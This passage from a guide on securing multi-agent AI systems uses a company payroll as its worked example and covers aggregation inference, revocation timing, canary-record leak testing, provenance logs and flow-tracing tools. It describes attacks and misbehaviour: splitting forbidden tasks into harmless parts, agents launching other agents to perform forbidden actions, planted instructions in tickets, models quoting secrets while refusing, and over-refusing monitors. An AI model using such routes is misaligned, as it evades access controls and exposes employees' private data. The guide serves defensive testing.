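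The masking worked only on named fields. In seven cases, the protected name appeared elsewhere, such as in a free-text remark, and it reached the model every time. A company that relies on masking should keep sensitive values in separate fields and assume that free text could contain anything its author might have known.

Asking the model to keep a secret is a poor substitute for limiting its authority. In another of Lee and Lee's experiments, models revealed protected values in 52 of 895 answers to adversarial requests. In 27 of those answers, the model quoted the value while refusing the request.

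### Permitted pieces of a forbidden whole

An agent can also infer protected data from data it is allowed to read. Suppose the planning agent can read a list of staff by pay grade and the published salary for each grade. If only one person is in the top grade, combining the two gives that person's salary. The intersection rule allows both requests because everyone in the chain is allowed to make them, and neither request accesses payroll.

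Permission to read each of the sources d₁ to dⱼ doesn't establish permission to know the result r = f(d₁, …, dⱼ) that an agent produces by combining them. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* calls this problem aggregation inference. Census offices have long dealt with the same problem, but they choose the function f. With an agent, f is whatever the model does with its sources, which it may find while it works.

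The paper cites an attack that split forbidden business tasks into harmless-looking parts and succeeded in 71 per cent of trials across 14 scenarios. In another study, agents with web search identified people in anonymised interviews, although each search was harmless on its own.

The paper describes the general problem as unsolved. It recommends recording which sources contributed to each result, forbidding certain combinations, and checking results before delivering them. Muruaga's list of forbidden pairs is one way to forbid combinations, but it works only if it is complete. PCAS can also help because it keeps a history of the whole task. Lee and Lee suggest giving each session a budget for sensitive information, but they haven't designed it yet.

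A company can at least check for combinations of payroll facts that it already knows reveal a salary. It could list these facts, such as grade, bonus and tax band, and limit how many of them one chain can get about the same person. Enforcing the limit requires a record that covers the whole chain, because otherwise two agents could each fetch half the facts.

### Rights that outlast their withdrawal

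A company may withdraw a permission while a task is running. The effect depends on when the software checks permissions. A check at the start of the task adds little overhead but misses later changes. A check at each access catches the change but may leave the task half finished. A check before delivery can stop the requester from seeing the result, but the agents have already read the data by then.

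Lee and Lee measured what checking each access costs, using two companies' data-sharing software on a test system:

| How the software checked | Added time per tool call | First refusal after withdrawal | Actions still allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At every action | 20.4 milliseconds | 34 milliseconds | 0 |
| With answers stored for five seconds | 0.04 milliseconds | About 5 seconds | 99 |
| At every action, without reading the list of withdrawals | Not measured | None within 30 seconds | 439 |

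Checking every action added about one second to a 50-step task. That seems an acceptable delay for payroll, though perhaps not for a system that makes thousands of harmless calls. The last row is a warning for assessors because this software recorded withdrawn agreements in a separate list, so a check that read only the agreements kept approving requests after they were withdrawn.

Short-lived tokens limit what an agent can do after its access is withdrawn, but it can still do a lot before its token expires. An agent that makes ten calls a second could make 3,000 more if its token has five minutes left. If the token had to be renewed after every 20 calls, the agent could make at most 20 more, however fast it works. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* cites an analysis by Parakhin that found 120 times fewer unauthorised operations when tokens expired after a set number of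 uses instead of a set time.

Withdrawing one grant may also leave another in place, so the software needs a record of who granted what to whom. Choi and colleagues calculated that, for N agents and one permission, the software needs about N bits if nobody can withdraw grants, and up to about N² bits if grants can be withdrawn freely. For 20 agents, the larger figure is about 400 bits, or 50 bytes, so storage is not a reason to omit the record.

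A language model shouldn't keep the record of grants and withdrawals. Choi and colleagues gave four models short extracts of past grants and withdrawals and asked about pairs of similar cases that required opposite decisions. With only the extracts, the models got both cases right in at most 2 of 16 pairs. When the researchers also supplied the correct decision from a trusted record, the models got 15 or 16 pairs right.

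Sometimes nobody has withdrawn anything, but an agent in the chain is no longer trustworthy. If an attacker takes over the planning agent, the finance agent's credentials stay valid. Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, distinguish the most an agent may do under its delegation, D, from what it may do at time t, E(t), and require

E(t) ⊆ D

A security alert about any agent in the chain can shrink E(t) for the affected branch while other tasks continue. An alert about a later agent can also restrict the earlier ones that depend on its work. If the software can't tell whether an agent is compromised, it refuses the request. Khan and Syed present a model but no experiment, and the model depends on something else detecting the compromise in time.

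None of these methods can take back a salary figure that an agent has already read and passed on. The company can only trace where it went, which requires a record of every result that later agents derived from it.

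## Testing whether the indirect paths are closed

Suppose the six-agent company has restricted its agents and shared services so that, according to its map, only Finance can obtain individual salaries and the other agents can get no more than the cost of a shift. The map shows what the settings should do, so a log filter with a bug looks the same on it as one that works. The company can test the restrictions by putting a harmless, recognisable record into payroll and trying to retrieve it through the other agents.

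### The procedure

1. Choose one asset and write down who may learn what from it. Here, accounts staff may learn individual salaries, and managers only the cost of a shift.
2. Add fictional employees to a test copy of payroll, so that nobody pays them by accident. Use new ones for each path, so that a record left in a log by one test doesn't look like a leak in the next.
3. Cause a leak on purpose, to confirm that the test can detect one.
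4. Take a path from the map, go to the end furthest from payroll, and request the fictional employee's pay under the least privileged identity there. This might be Scheduling's own account or a customer who can only open tickets.
5. If the path depends on planted text, have that identity write the text. Then have an authorised employee do an ordinary task that involves reading it, as the administrator did in the ServiceNow case.
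6. Check the log to confirm that the request took the intended path.
7. Search every reply, message between agents, tool input and result, memory, index, cache, file and log for the fictional employee. Search again after the overnight jobs have run.
8. Wherever the record turns up, look up who can read that place.

Some platforms let agents create other agents. Reid and colleagues describe an agent that lacks a permission and launches a second agent to perform the forbidden action. Testers should try this too on such platforms.

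A test should search the agents' messages and shared memory as well as the final answer. In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) gave agents sensitive records in simulated healthcare, finance, legal and corporate tasks. When several agents worked together, data that the task didn't require appeared in the final answer in 27.2 per cent of runs. It appeared in the answer, the agents' messages or their shared memory in 68.9 per cent. A tester who read only the answers would have missed about three in five of the leaking runs. *AgentLeak* counts any unnecessary sharing between agents as a leak, which is a stricter standard than many companies would use.

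Testers can find leaks with far fewer requests if they have a map of which functions can supply data to which others. *AgentRaft* (2026) describes a tool that looks for agents sending outside parties more data than a task requires. Guided by such a map, 150 test requests exposed 75 of 76 known leaking chains. The same number of requests without the map exposed only seven or nine, depending on how the researchers judged the results.

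That comparison somewhat overstates the map's benefit, because the map-guided tool had found those 76 chains in the first place. Even with the map, about 7 per cent of the tool's 2,370 requests never took the intended route. Counting such requests as passes would be wrong, because they did not test that route.

### Marks that survive rewriting

A random code is the easiest mark to search for, but a model may leave it out or paraphrase the record around it. El Yagoubi and colleagues compared search methods on 1,000 pieces of text. An exact search for planted codes produced no false alarms but found 8 per cent of the leaks. Adding patterns for data such as card numbers raised the share found to 18 per cent. Adding a language model to look for reworded information raised it to 93 per cent, with false alarms on about 5 per cent of the clean texts.

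The fictional employee should therefore have several kinds of mark. *ContextLeak* (2025) uses random characters, rare words and false facts. In payroll, these could be a random staff code, a rare surname, and an allowance for working at an office the company has never had. If an agent mentions that somebody still gets the allowance, the tester can recognise the leak even if the agent omits the name and code.

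Marks should be in the visible text, because marks that depend on a file's format are typically lost when somebody copies or extracts the text (*Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries*, 2026). Codes may be removed too, since *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) found that some filters remove anything that looks like an identifier. The search for marks should also allow for small changes. *AgentFairBench* (2026) looks for an exact match first and then for strings that differ by a few characters.

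Searching for marks won't detect a salary that someone calculates from two totals. To test for this, the tester can request a team's shift cost, add the fictional employee to the team, and request the cost again. If the difference reveals the employee's pay, the path is open.

### Causing a leak on purpose

A clean result is evidence that a path is closed only if the search could have found the mark. To check this, the tester can give the code runner in the test copy its old access to payroll and have Coding ask for the fictional employee's pay. The mark should appear in both the runner's output and Coding's reply. If it doesn't, something is wrong with the test. Once it does, the tester removes the access and repeats the request, which should now fail.

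This positive control covers only the places the leak passed through. The tester should also write a mark directly into each memory, index and log, and confirm that the search finds it there. A few paraphrased marks will show how much the language model misses.

### Tests of permissions and tests of behaviour

If no rule allows Scheduling to call Finance, the platform should refuse the call every time, whatever the model writes. One attempt can be enough to test that configuration, provided the tester has reproduced it accurately. If several servers enforce the access rules, the tester should try the call on each one. The tester should also try it while the login service is down, because some gateways grant wider access when they can't complete a check.

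*MAP-Graph* (2026) describes a shared memory that checks permissions in ordinary software. On a common set of 540 tasks, it rejected every observed unauthorised read with each of three language models. But there were 95 unnecessary interventions in tasks that should have gone ahead. Testers should therefore include requests that the system ought to allow, since a system that refuses everything would pass a test for leaks.

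Whether Finance mentions a salary in a free-text answer depends on how the model behaves, and the model may withhold the salary nine times and include it the tenth. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) found that repeated sampling can expose unsafe answers that a tester would miss by stopping after one refusal, even at ordinary settings and without a specially written prompt.

### What 300 clean tries establish

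Suppose a request leaks with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance of n clean tries in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the 95 per cent upper bound on p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Clean tries | Upper bound per try | Chance of at least one leak in 100 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
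| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

If a company's agents receive a hundred such requests a day, it could pass a test of 300 tries and still have a leak on most days. The true leak rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't show that.

The bound also applies only to the kinds of request in the test. Asking one question 300 times gives little evidence of how the system will handle a different question. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that near-duplicates, independently varied requests and attacks that adapt to earlier answers give different cumulative results. It recommends fixing the number of tries in advance, so that testers can't stop when the results suit them, and reporting both the rate per try and the cumulative rate.

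Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a safety report on the model, shows that success rates vary widely with the kind of attack. In coding tasks, a fixed collection of planted instructions had a success rate of 0.3 per cent within 15 tries. Anthropic also tested the model with an attack tool that had been trained against earlier Claude models on 40 coding scenarios. On the same scenarios, 9.26 per cent of the tool's tries against Fable 5.1 succeeded, and with 200 tries per scenario it succeeded at least once in 31 of the 40. Extra detectors reduced these figures to 2.05 per cent and 18 scenarios.

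Anthropic calls this a deliberately permissive test, since real attackers usually can't practise on the system they want to attack. But NIST reported a similar pattern for an older Claude model. That model resisted previously tested attacks much better than its predecessor did, but it did far worse against new attacks written for it.

The success rate in Anthropic's test also varied by scenario. In nine scenarios, none of the 200 tries succeeded, although about one try in eleven succeeded overall. A company should report results for each path, because an average could hide one path that leaks often among many that never do.

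A model's refusal is weak evidence that a path is closed. If only the model's judgement keeps Finance from revealing a salary, the company should record the path as open, no matter how many times the model refused.

### What the logs must record

Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which only 28 per cent of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person across all their environments. The usual logs don't contain enough information to do this. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) explains that a log of tool calls records what happened and when, but not which result an agent used in which later action. An agent may look up one fact and act on another, so the order of events can suggest a connection that doesn't exist.

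*Airlock* (2026) records three kinds of link: which data an action used, which earlier session it continued, and which task started it. If an agent doesn't declare which inputs it used, the system counts every input the agent received as used. This overstates the links, but when looking for leaks, that is safer than missing some.

For a manager's question about the cost of a shift, the entry for Finance's use of payroll might look like this:

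| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Request and step | Request 4107, step 3, started by step 2 |
| Time | 3 December 2026, 10:42:07 |
| First requester | Warehouse manager, logged in as M-22 |
| Approved task | Estimate the cost of a Saturday shift |
| Chain and limits | M-22: team totals; Orchestrator: team totals; Finance: all pay, limited here to team totals |
| Account used | Finance's service account |
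| Operation and inputs | Shift cost, warehouse team, 8 hours |
| Source of the inputs | Message 881 from Orchestrator, version 2 |
| Decision | Allowed by rule 12, policy version 58 |
| Result and recipient | Item 902, a team total, sent to Orchestrator |
| Versions | The model that answered; tool definition 7 |

A reviewer can start with this entry and follow the step numbers back to the manager, or follow item 902 forward to everyone who received it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) also records each agent's limits at every step, which lets an auditor see where an agent tried to exceed them. The log must also include refused requests.

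The log should record which model answered, because it may not be the one the company selected. In Anthropic's tests with the fixed collection, safety filters switched roughly half of Fable 5.1's coding runs to an older model.

When an agent saves a note, the log should record which agent wrote it and which agents later used it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace agents' actions, recommends this for systems where agents share claims. Without this record, investigators can't trace data past the shared memory.

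Surapani and colleagues recommend storage that only accepts additions, so that an attacker who takes over an agent can't erase the evidence. They also warn that a complete log is a valuable target. The sample entry therefore refers to the result by number instead of repeating it. Replacing a salary with an ordinary hash, a short code computed from the value, wouldn't protect it, because somebody could hash every plausible salary and look for a match.

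### Tools that trace flows

Reading these logs by hand is slow. *AgentTrails* (2026) describes a tool that turns raw logs from different agent systems into a graph showing which steps produced the data that other steps used. The tool separates exact links from those inferred by a model, so a reviewer knows which links to check.

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which traces whether material from a chosen source influenced a later action, such as sending an email. NeuroTaint builds a graph from the log, including what agents saved to memory and retrieved later. It then looks for the source's content in the action, even if reworded. If it finds none, it asks a language model whether the agent would still have taken the action if the source had contained something neutral.

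Cai and colleagues tested it on 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks, half with a real flow and half without. They compared it with FIDES, a system that relies mainly on labels and known routes between tools. The table also includes the other tools with published figures, but those figures come from different tasks and can't be used to rank the tools.

| Method | What it detects | Found | False alarms |
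|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | Flows from a source to an action | 187 of 200 | 16 of 200 clean scenarios |
| FIDES | Flows from a source to an action | 108 of 200 | 106 of 200 clean scenarios |
| Full search by El Yagoubi and colleagues | Protected data in a piece of text | 93% | About 5% of clean texts |
| *AgentRaft* | Unnecessary data sent to outsiders | No overall figure | 24 of 319 reported chains |

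NeuroTaint found 28 of the 30 flows that crossed between sessions or agents, the most relevant kind here. Most of its misses involved text that agents had paraphrased repeatedly. However, its developers built the benchmark used to test it. NeuroTaint also requires a full log that includes the model's intermediate reasoning, which a company may not have.

Its false alarms could also be a burden in daily use. If one request in 1,000 leaks data and the tool wrongly flags 8 per cent of the others, a reviewer will get about 80 false alarms for each real leak. The number may be lower in practice, because many of the clean scenarios were deliberately difficult. The tool seems better suited to examining a few hundred test runs than to monitoring all of a company's traffic.

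### Deciding whether to accept the system

The company can accept the system for payroll once every path on the map is either closed by a permission that passed its test or listed as open with a reason, an owner and a limit. Stevens (2026) observes in *Mapping the Agent Before Anyone Attacks It* that each of an agent's tools usually has an owner and an access review, but the chain between them often has no owner. The head of payroll should own the paths left open, and software outside the model has to enforce their limits.

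| Path | Result | Reason to keep it | Owner | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling to Finance | Closed; platform refused the call | None | None needed | No connection |
| Manager to Orchestrator to Finance | Open | Managers need shift costs | Head of payroll | Cost for one existing team; expires 31 March 2027 |
| Customer's ticket to Support to Orchestrator to Finance | Open; no leak in 300 tries of one kind of request | Support passes on difficult questions | Head of payroll | At most the cost of a shift |
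| Supplier's rota tool to Scheduling | Not examined; supplier refused testing | Imports staff availability | Head of payroll, until tested | No limit confirmed |

On this evidence, the company shouldn't accept the system yet. The supplier's tool has no confirmed limit, and the head of payroll may decide that a customer shouldn't learn even the cost of a shift.

An acceptance also lapses when the system changes. The company should retest after any of these events:

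- Somebody adds an agent, tool, connection or shared service, or changes a role or access list. The company should search the map again and repeat the permission tests on the affected paths.
- The model or its instructions change. The behaviour tests then need repeating, but a permission that doesn't depend on the model needs no new test.
- A tool changes. Surapani and colleagues recommend tying each approval to the tool's version and to a hash of its definition. A supplier can change what a tool does without changing either, so occasional retests are worthwhile anyway.
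- Somebody withdraws a permission. Zhou and Zhang warn that saved results and delegated work can outlast the access behind them. The tester should withdraw the permission during a long task, since, as Reid and colleagues note, the change has to interrupt agents that are already working.
- A leak occurs, or researchers publish a new kind of attack that could work on an open path.

Paths that nobody could test should count as open. The report should list each one and give the reason it couldn't be tested, the data it could expose at worst, and who has accepted the risk. It shouldn't reduce them to a score, because "48 of 50 paths passed" sounds reassuring even if the other two lead to payroll data. If nobody will accept the risk of an untested path, the company should disconnect it until it can be tested.
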